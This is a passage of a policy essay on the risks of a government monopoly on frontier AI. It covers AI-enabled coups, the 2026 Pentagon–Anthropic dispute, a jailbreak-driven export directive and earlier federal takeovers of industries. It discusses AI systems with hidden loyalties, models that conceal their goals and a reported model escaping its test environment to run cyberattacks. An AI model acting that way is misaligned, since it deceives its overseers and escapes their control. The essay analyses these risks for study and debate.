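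Researchers could learn how much Chinese developers depend on distillation by watching what happens when American companies block more of the fraudulent accounts. If Chinese models then fell further behind, especially in the abilities the copiers had targeted, tighter control of access would be worth more than present figures suggest. If the gap stayed at a few months, a monopoly could do little to widen it by keeping its models from the public.

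A test on separate companies can't show how much harder China would try to steal from a merged project. The government would find that out only after the merger. By then, researchers from every company would have learned the others' methods, and they would keep that knowledge even if the companies were separated again.

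## Could a government with sole control use it to stay in power?

Even if a government could prevent all theft of its models, its own leaders would still have them. People who distrust a state monopoly have several worries, which they don't always separate. Officials might be incompetent, and build worse models than a company would or leave good ones unused. A governing party might use the models for partisan ends, such as investigating its opponents. A small group might use them to seize power permanently.

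Voters can replace an incompetent government by electing another. Partisan use of the models is harder to end because it can tilt the election in which voters would remove the government. After a permanent seizure of power, there would be no later government to take back control. A small group staging an AI-enabled coup would rely on AI instead of human supporters, so fewer people could turn against it.

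### Why rulers need other people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on others. They need soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse, delay or talk to a journalist.

A coup may need very few active supporters. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains this with an argument from the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most side with whoever they expect to win. The plotters seize a radio station and announce that the army supports them, and if nobody objects, the army soon supports them.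 But many more people still have to stand aside, which is hard to arrange in the United States, where soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

Elected leaders usually take a slower route, the executive coup, in which they fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists and remove the limits on their power one at a time. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. This route also requires many people's cooperation. The leader has to give supporters a plausible reason for each step, and some of them will balk at the worst steps.

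AI could do much of the work that governments now need officials to do. If a president wanted the tax authority to investigate everyone who had given money to the opposition, it would now take hundreds of auditors, and any of them could tell a newspaper. An AI system could go through every donor's accounts in a few days, and it would tell nobody unless its developers had trained it to. The president might not need a new law, because governments have many legal powers that they seldom use for lack of staff. Forethought warns that cheap AI labour would let them enforce the law selectively against opponents.

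Citizens could also lose some of their economic influence. A government funded mainly by taxes on a few AI companies would have less reason to care whether its citizens prospered, as has happened in some oil-rich countries. A general strike would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

### Loyal machines and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three developments that would make a coup easier. The most direct is AI that puts an office holder's orders above the law. A president could argue that military robots should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones do now. But in today's military systems, human operators decide whether an order is legal. A robot that replaced them would have to make that decision itself and sometimes refuse, and generals may not trust it to do that. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army built to obey the president would violate the spirit of the Constitution,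 but he wasn't confident that the text forbids one.

Training the robots to follow the law would be safer, but in a constitutional crisis people disagree about what the law is. Whoever automated an army would be deciding in advance which side it took, perhaps without having thought about it. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, also worried that the robots might obey the law too strictly, since the American colonies broke British law to become independent. Davidson agreed this was a problem.

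AI could also have a hidden loyalty, serving one person while appearing to serve the institution that uses it. Researchers have built proof-of-concept models that conceal their goals, though in 2025 Forethought considered their deception basic and easy to detect. Detection could become harder if AI took over most AI research, because fewer people would see how each model was made. The head of an AI project has the most reason to hide a loyalty, because a president can ask for loyal systems openly. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, the director of a national project replaces its researchers with AI, and the military then buys systems that are secretly loyal to him. A government that merged the labs to restrain their executives might therefore give one director more power than any of those executives had.

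The remaining development is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else. They could use it for propaganda, political strategy, hacking or finding loopholes in the constitution. Rising costs or a government merger could reduce the number of developers. Within each developer, security rules could keep the strongest models from ordinary staff while the chief executive or the president demanded an exemption. Davidson is unsure that exclusive access would be enough on its own. He thinks its most obvious use would be working out how to get loyal systems into the army and civil service.

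### How access changes the risk

The security argument favours giving dangerous capabilities to as few people as possible. Forethought accepts that wider access helps terrorists and hostile states, but points out that narrow access helps anyone planning a coup. The two risks change differently as more people gain access:

| Who can use a dangerous capability | Risk of a coup | Risk of proliferation |
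|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Low, unless one insider gets round the safeguards | Lowest |
| One person or group | Highest | Low |
| Several independent groups | Lower | Higher |
| Everyone | Lowest | Highest |

Forethought strongly recommends against the second row. It doesn't quantify either risk, but moving from one group to several could remove much of the danger of a coup while keeping the capability from nearly everyone who might use it for terrorism. The case for a single holder looks weaker in this comparison than when theft is the only danger considered.

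Some AI capabilities should be shared more widely than others. Forethought would make most capabilities public, including help with strategy and planning where possible, because they do little harm when everyone has them. It would give hacking abilities first to the people who defend important systems, and would let auditors as well as employees use models that can do AI research. It would keep weapons research restricted and have several government bodies oversee it.

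A state project could share access without copying the weights by keeping its models in one data centre and letting judges, auditors and legislators from every party use them through a secure connection. This would add much less risk of theft than giving each a copy. But the president could order the project to cut the connection during a dispute, when the legislators most needed it. Access through a second developer with its own models and computers would be harder to cut off, though that developer would also give foreign spies a second target.

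### Whether company leaders would be safer

The leaders of AI companies could attempt a coup too, and in some ways they face fewer constraints than a president. Elections, courts and a legislature constrain a president, while a chief executive answers to a board. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, he was reinstated within a week. Company leaders also have exclusive access to their newest models by default, while a president would have to intervene to get it. Davidson expects many company leaders to use their models to gain influence, and says that Elon Musk has already altered Grok's instructions to promote political views he likes.

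Arms manufacturers have long made dangerous products, and Davidson knows of none that has staged a coup in its own country. They don't command the soldiers who use their weapons, and a government buys from several manufacturers. Both protections would weaken if the weapons needed no soldiers and one company's AI designed most of them.

A company's chief executive would still have a harder task than a president, because the military would have to adopt the company's systems without discovering whom they really obeyed. Davidson told AXRP that this might be technically impossible. A president could act openly and claim a legitimate reason for each step. The president's task would be even easier if the government owned the only project, because no supplier could object in the way Anthropic did over military uses of its models.

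An executive coup works by weakening the elections and courts that normally constrain a president. How much they would help depends on how quickly the president could weaken them. A court that takes a year to hear a case can stop a leader who needs ten years to fill the civil service with loyalists, but it might act too late if AI could replace the civil servants in months.

Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he calls "very made up". He supposes that a coup needs two unlikely steps, such as a leader deciding to do something outrageous and the technology then working. If each had a 40% chance, the chance of both would be 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which he treats as roughly the same as 10%. He also wondered whether the answer should be higher, because either a company or a president might try. The calculation is useful mainly for showing where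 someone might disagree, since a reader who gave each step a 10% chance would get 1%.

### How often democracies break down

Political scientists have counted more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, or over three a year. There were typically around 150 countries in that period, so the average country had about a 2% chance of a successful coup in any year. That average is a poor guide to the United States, because coups were rare in established democracies. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990, no democracy collapsed in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975.

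Wealth has protected countries less reliably against elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their power. Hungary's income was well above that level when its government began to weaken the courts after 2010, and Davidson calls it perhaps the best recent example of democratic decline. He concludes that mature democracies resist military coups well and executive coups less well. The president is therefore a more likely threat than a general in a state AI project.

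Even a small yearly risk adds up if the result is permanent. Suppose a country has a 0.1% chance each year of losing its democracy for good, and that sole control of AI raises this to 0.5%. Over 20 years, sole control would raise the total risk from about 2% to nearly 10%. Nobody knows the real figures. We can't infer from history how democracies would fare if rulers didn't need soldiers and officials, because every past ruler did.

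### How close the technology is

The most alarming scenarios need AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and some also need robots that can fully replace soldiers. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that these capabilities were far beyond the AI of the time. AI has since come closest to that level in hacking. In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and carried out more than 17,000 cyberattacks, according to *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls* (Mitchell, 2026). But hacking would not give a plotter control of human soldiers, and no country has replaced them with machines.

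Analysts and officials are easier to replace with AI than soldiers are. American models already run on the Pentagon's classified networks. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that President Trump issued two directives in June 2026, on AI security and national security, both with the stated aim of speeding up the adoption of advanced AI. But so far the models help officials with their work, which is much less than running a department without them.

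Davidson expected AI to learn political strategy later than programming or mathematics, because a strategist may wait years to find out whether a plan worked. The failures of AI agents at open-ended research suggest he was right to expect a delay, though developers' unreleased models may be better at such work.

Partisan use needs much less than this. Existing models can already search records for an opponent's mistakes or write a different campaign message for every voter. A government doesn't need the only frontier model to do these things, but if it had the only one, the opposition would have to respond with weaker tools.

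A leader trying to become a dictator would also have to trust the AI. A president who gave a model control of a robot army might lose power to it if the model only seemed loyal. That risk could deter a cautious leader, but Davidson points out that a leader who wrongly believed the model was loyal would go ahead anyway.

### Whom people trust

Most Americans don't trust the government to handle AI well, and their answers depend heavily on who is in office. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compared surveys from 2024, when Joe Biden was president, and February 2026, when Donald Trump was. The figures are the shares of adults with little or no confidence:

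| | All, 2024 | All, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government will regulate AI effectively | 62% | 67% | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| Companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 59% | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Distrust of the government rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans. Many people evidently trust a particular administration more than the government as an institution, and a state AI project would pass from one administration to the next. Even so, 61% of Republicans doubted the government while their own party was in power.

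Pew asked whether the government could regulate AI and whether companies would behave responsibly. Neither question was about owning models, so these figures don't show that people would prefer companies to hold them. The regulation question is also mostly about competence, and someone who expects officials to write bad rules may not fear a coup.

People can distrust the government and still want more rules. In October, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66% of Americans wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. They most trusted independent experts outside government and industry to regulate it. An NBC News poll in February and March found that voters trusted neither party to handle AI, according to The Washington Times (2026). Millman (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More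 Regulation of AI*, reports that distrust of technology companies also crosses party lines.

On 14 September 2026, after several AI leaders had called for slower development and better regulation, Trump wrote on his social media site, Truth Social, that the only control or "guardrails" AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He also claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies" (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'*).

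The post doesn't show that Trump plans to misuse AI, and his position has varied. In July he had told a reporter, "We're looking at controls", and two weeks after the post he signed the voluntary accord with AI companies. But if the president is the only guardrail, nothing restrains a bad president. Trump's supporters would also have to accept this arrangement under a Democratic president, and judging by the Pew figures, many of them wouldn't.

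*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters over the following two days, found that 19% approved of Trump's handling of AI policy and 52% disapproved. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his work as president, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% weren't sure. The poll had no question about the post, so it can't show whether the post changed anyone's mind.

### If there has to be a single project

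Forethought advises governments to avoid a single AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, such as theft or a reckless race between companies. With only one project, outsiders would lack the skill to check its models for hidden loyalties, and the project couldn't reliably check itself. The armed forces would depend on one supplier, so a single flaw or hidden loyalty could affect all their AI systems at once.

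If a government goes ahead anyway, Forethought wants it to centralise as little as possible. It prefers a partnership with private companies to nationalisation, and would let several organisations sell access to the project's models. Legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the work. Written rules would forbid anyone to use the models for a politician's or party's gain, and no official could make the most important decisions alone. The ban on political use directly addresses the worry about partisan use, while dividing authority matters most for preventing a seizure of power. Neither would do much about incompetence, and the extra approvals could slow the project.

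Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a carefully designed central project could carry less risk of a coup than the current arrangement, because so little now constrains the companies or a president who demands their models. He thought several well-regulated projects would be better still. Two developers could check each other's models for hidden loyalties, and the military could let one company's AI operate a robot while another company's AI could switch it off.

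A leader determined to seize power could remove many of these safeguards. Forethought replies that some leaders would never plan a coup but might take part in one if it became easy. A rule that three officials must approve an order could stop a president who was tempted during a crisis, though it might not stop one who had spent years preparing to get around it.

Leaders could also abuse the safeguards. A president who claimed to be preventing a coup could install allies to supervise the AI companies, dismiss executives who supported the other party and demand access to every model. Each step might look like oversight, and the president might believe the opposition would do worse. Together, these steps would give the president something close to the sole control the safeguards were meant to prevent.

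Forethought's advice to involve legislators from all the major parties partly addresses this problem. If the opposition's representatives can use the same models as the president, see the same records and keep their posts without the president's consent, they can tell whether the supervisors are preventing a coup or preparing one. Their posts need to be secure because a president who could dismiss them could do so as soon as they spoke out.

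## How the United States used its power over developers in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice used its power against Anthropic without owning any part of the company. It demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its models, and blacklisted the company when it refused. In June it ordered Anthropic to withhold two new models from foreigners, which took them offline for everyone. The disputes were about who may refuse a use of a model and who may withdraw a model from the market.

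### Two limits in a military contract

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives an account, based mainly on facts that neither side disputed, of how the relationship broke down. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The company offered national security users a special version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than its commercial customers got. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without a human decision.

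These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop a prohibited use.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal. Officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required a similar clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

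Anthropic limited Claude's use in weapons because it thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run them, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. It limited surveillance because, it argued, existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. For example, if an agency could lawfully buy location records for millions of phones, it might have only enough analysts to study a few hundred people. With Claude, it could write a profile of everyone in the records, and a contract for all lawful uses would permit this.

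The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier deciding how the armed forces operate. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said in a court declaration that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions, but that officials would have to call the company in real time to get one. An officer could then have to wait for the company's answer during an operation.

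Michael also distrusted Anthropic because one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to media reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to this use of Claude.

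### From a deadline to a blacklist

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on Friday the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because applying the label would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security, while invoking the act would treat it as essential.

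Amodei refused on the 26th. He had already offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline passed, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, the order barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Within days, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and other agencies cut off or suspended access.

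The formal decision came on 3 March and was much narrower than the posts. It excluded Anthropic from supplying the Pentagon's national security systems, directly or through other contractors, and officials then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Michael had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March, three days after the announcements. He argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war, and that it had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two days later, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

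The government threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic's limits but never did. Lawfare, a legal publication, judged at the time that officials had apparently dropped the idea in favour of the blacklist. As a result, no court has decided whether a president can use the act to make a developer remove restrictions from a model. That question also matters for any plan to build a national project through compulsory contracts.

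### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, which have to be challenged in different courts. On 9 March, Anthropic sued in California over a 2010 law and in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, over the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It won in California and lost in the D.C. Circuit.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
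|---|---|---|
| Law | 2010 law | 2018 law |
| Who can pose the risk? | "An adversary" who may "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may "manipulate" one |
| Was it unlawful to give Anthropic no hearing first? | Yes | No, and any error in the notice was harmless |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won, 27 August | Pentagon won 2–1, 25 September |

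Judge Lin had already ruled provisionally for Anthropic in March, as Roger Parloff reported for Lawfare. Her final ruling rejected the claim that the company could sabotage its own product. Once the Pentagon has a copy of Claude on its systems, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down. Any new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test it first. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its main remaining reason was distrust of the company. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance". She also noted that they later discussed Mythos, Anthropic's new cybersecurity model, with the company, and that the NSA had reportedly begun using it.

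In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a company does. In response to the point about sabotage, the judges said that the Pentagon will need newer versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves during training. They also said Hegseth didn't have to examine every possible use of Claude before deciding on a complete break with the company.

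Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the 2018 law as covering deliberate, deceptive subversion, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage. Anthropic had openly enforced the terms of its contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts can both be right about the laws, since the 2010 law is narrower and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of it. They disagree more directly about the government's motive. Anthropic's refusal of a contract term explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it explains less well why Hegseth tried to stop military contractors from using Claude in unrelated work, or why the Treasury had to stop using it. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 law,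 so its account of the motive is more convincing for that exclusion than for the whole campaign.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the exclusion stands until the court acts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

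### The June memorandum on military AI

On 5 June, two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider the exclusion, Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to ensure that no company "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also ensure that no company can make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

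The agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means". A clause can forbid a company to switch off a model that runs in its own data centre, but the company would still be able to do so. To remove that ability, an agency would need its own copy on computers that the company can't reach. The memorandum also calls for secure government computing facilities and for exchanges through which agencies can share models. If agencies followed it strictly, the government would therefore hold more copies of frontier models, though the developers would still own them.

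By Judge Lin's account, Anthropic already met the technical requirement, because it couldn't interfere with the copies the Pentagon was using. It is less clear whether its two limits would violate the new policy. The memorandum doesn't contain the phrase "all lawful uses", but an official could argue that a contractual ban on autonomous weapons prevents the use of a system that soldiers depend on.

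Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. They can end a contract because the company has broken it or for the government's convenience. The memorandum defines terms such as "steerability" and "chain of command" but doesn't specify how many incidents make a pattern. An agency that still needs the company can grant a waiver of up to a year. The agency must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum doesn't require it to tell Congress or the public.

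Some of the memorandum would restrain the government. Agencies must bring in models from several suppliers, which would make them less dependent on any one company. They may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and commanders are responsible for compliance. The civil liberties group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed the references to constitutional rights as lip service. Anthropic's objection was to surveillance that the law permits, which the ban doesn't cover.

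Outsiders would struggle to enforce these restraints. The memorandum creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, and it orders a classified annex, which the public can't read. It also gives the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. The law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the revision might radically change how the United States uses AI in war. Anthropic had wanted to settle part of that question in its contract, but the memorandum leaves it to the Pentagon, which would use the weapons.

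### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump's order on voluntary testing, the company received a government directive under export-control law to suspend access by any foreign national. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

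Under American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export. The directive applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, including those employed by Anthropic. A hospital in Ohio would have had to stop a Canadian doctor on its staff from using Fable 5, while its American doctors could continue to use it.

ICTbusiness' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models* explains that Anthropic would have had to verify every user's nationality to comply with such a rule. The company had no reliable way to do this, because an address or payment card shows where a customer lives or banks, which is a poor guide to citizenship. It therefore switched off both models for everyone and left its older models running. A more precise order, such as one that blocked certain countries or required a particular safeguard, might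 have left most customers with access.

The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Users apparently asked Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company had also reviewed a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, known flaws, which it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

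A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, matters more than a narrow one. Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, despite thousands of hours of testing by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others. It expected someone to find one eventually, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. It had therefore tried to make broad jailbreaks hard to find, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a model if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall it.

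If this account is complete, the directive protected very little, since an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 instead. But Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, and officials may have had intelligence they didn't share with it. Officials also had a good reason not to publish a working jailbreak, since attackers could have copied it. That doesn't explain why they gave Anthropic so few details, because the company needed to know the method to block it.

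The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, but in July only some American organisations could use Mythos. Even an 18-day interruption is expensive for a company whose models lose their advantage within months.

### Requests without an order

Officials don't always need an order to influence developers. In 2026 the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the methods that keep messages and payments secret. A small team that coordinated with the agency would do any further work.

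The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

The NSA has a reasonable case for caution, because a serious weakness could expose banks and hospitals before engineers can replace the affected software. It also has a conflict of interest, because its spies could benefit from a weakness that nobody else knew about. A pause might keep the discovery from criminals, but it might also delay research on a replacement.

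A company can legally decline a government request, and the joint statement suggests that these two may have accepted only part of this one. But developers have seen the government blacklist Anthropic over a contract term and force the withdrawal of two models in a single evening, which makes its requests harder to refuse.

### Private vetoes and public discretion

Supporters of the government see the first dispute as elected officials taking back a decision that a company had no right to make. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit, accepts that Anthropic may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks the company can't become embedded in military systems while, as AFPI wrote, "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

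Some people who don't share Thayer's politics have a similar concern. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls the company's limits "reverse regulation", because a private firm was setting rules for its government. The article acknowledges that such terms are usually legal and common, but argues that companies shouldn't use their leverage to settle basic questions of privacy and national security. A limit in a contract also lasts only as long as the company wants it to, so Anthropic could drop its ban on mass surveillance next year and no citizen could challenge the decision in court.

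This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon choose another supplier. Judge Lin agreed that it could, and Amodei had offered to help with the change. Ending the contract would have removed the private veto completely. The argument gives much less support to the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The demand for all lawful uses came from Hegseth's own memorandum, not from a vote in Congress, so in practice the choice was between limits set by a company and limits set by the department that wanted to use the model.

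Critics think the larger problem is that officials could act without clear standards. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a law against foreign espionage into a means of coercing ordinary suppliers. A software company that licenses its product for some uses and not others could now be considered a security risk, even if it is open about the terms. Early on, Lawfare accepted that Claude raised real questions about a supplier's reliability, but thought Hegseth had gone beyond what the law allowed.

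The criticism is stronger for the Fable 5 directive than for the exclusion. Congress wrote the 2018 law behind the exclusion, the Pentagon eventually gave Anthropic its supporting documents, and three judges reviewed the decision. With Fable 5, the company received a letter without details and had to act at once. Anthropic also wasn't refusing the government anything, so no private veto was at stake. The company agreed that officials should be able to block unsafe models, but only under a law with a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

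The two readings therefore conflict less than their supporters suggest. Someone can believe both that a president should decide how soldiers use AI and that the president should have to follow rules published in advance. The harder disagreement is about emergencies. With a published threshold, developers would know what to expect, but the next dangerous ability may be one that nobody thought to include, and officials would then want the power to act anyway.

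### How quickly anyone could stop the government

In both disputes the government acted within hours or days, and the courts took months:

| Government action | When it took effect | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Ban across federal agencies | Same day | Provisional court ruling for Anthropic within five weeks, final ruling after six months |
| Exclusion under the 2018 law | Immediately | Upheld 200 days after Anthropic went to court; request for rehearing filed |
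| Export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Same day | Lifted by the government after 18 days |

Anthropic had asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The court refused on 8 April. It decided that the risk of financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges from managing how the Pentagon obtained vital AI "during an active military conflict". Courts often treat emergencies this way, but the refusal meant that the exclusion had most of its effect before anyone had ruled on whether it was lawful. The Pentagon's 180 days for removing Claude ran out in early September, and the ruling came on the 25th. By then, other suppliers had taken over most of the Pentagon's classified AI work.

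If the full court rules for Anthropic, the company will be eligible for those contracts again, but the Pentagon won't have to give them back. Other developers now run the systems, and officials have learned to use them. Even if a developer wins in court after 200 days, the model it was fighting over may be out of date.

The fastest reversal came when the government lifted its own export directive after 18 days. Officials could act that quickly because they didn't have to persuade a judge or wait for Congress, and Anthropic was already working with them to restore access. That route depends on the same officials being willing to change their minds. They might have taken much longer with a company they wanted to punish, and in June the Pentagon had just refused to reconsider its exclusion of Anthropic.

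A request such as the NSA's is even harder for a court to review. If a developer quietly agrees to stop a line of research, there may be no order to challenge, and the customers, scientists and rival companies who would have benefited from the work may never learn that it stopped.

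## How governments have given up control of earlier technologies

American governments have taken control of important industries and technologies before, and later given up much of what they took. Four cases from the twentieth century differ in what ended the control and how long that took:

| | Who held control | Legal basis | What ended it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | The president, through a federal agency | Wartime law of 1916 | Act of Congress, 1920 | 26 months |
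| Nuclear fuel | The Army, then a civilian commission | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Act of Congress, 1964 | 18 years under the 1946 act |
| Steel mills | The commerce secretary | None that the courts accepted | Supreme Court, 1952 | 55 days |
| Clipper encryption keys | Two executive agencies | Voluntary standard | Too few buyers | A few years |

### Railways, 1917–1920

President Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in late December 1917, eight months after the United States entered the First World War. The network had a shortage of 148,000 freight cars that November, according to Financial History (2024). Wilson used a power that Congress had put into an army funding law in 1916.

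The railway companies kept their property. The Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) offered each company a yearly payment of up to its average operating income over the three years to June 1917. The government kept anything the lines earned beyond that, and had to return the tracks and trains in substantially as good repair as it had found them. A company that disputed the payment could go to a panel of referees and then to the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the government.

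The U.S. Congress passed an act that limited federal control of the railways to 21 months after the president proclaimed a ratified peace treaty. Congress called the act emergency legislation and declared that it implied nothing about who should own the railways in future. William McAdoo, who ran the railways for the government, thought 21 months was too short to plan and carry out improvements to the whole system. He wanted five more years but didn't get them, as Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* recounts.

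The time limit was flawed because it depended on a treaty. The Senate refused to ratify the Treaty of Versailles in November 1919, and in December the Supreme Court noted in a case about wartime prohibition that the president was still operating the railways. The United States didn't make peace with Germany until late 1921, so the limit alone could have let federal control run into 1923.

Control ended sooner because the president and Congress both wanted it to. Wilson announced in December 1919 that he would return the railways on 1 March, and U.S. Congress' *Transportation Act of 1920* (1920) set the time at 12:01 that morning. The act ended his wartime powers over fares, purchases and the companies' business, but left the 1916 law in force, so a later president could seize the railways in another war. Settling the accounts took much longer, and the agency that had run the railways lasted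 until 1939, according to the National Archives' *Guide to Federal Records*.

The government kept its own boats and barges, which it had acquired during the war for use on rivers and canals. The 1920 act transferred them to the War Department with orders to keep the services running. A state AI project could similarly leave some models in government hands. Anthropic could ask for the models it had trained before a takeover, but it would have a much weaker claim to models the project had trained since.

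### Nuclear technology from 1945

Officials hid the cost of the Manhattan Project in several agencies' budgets to keep the project secret from most of Congress, and four committee chairmen passed the funding requests through. This account comes from the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), a study of how Congress later oversaw nuclear technology.

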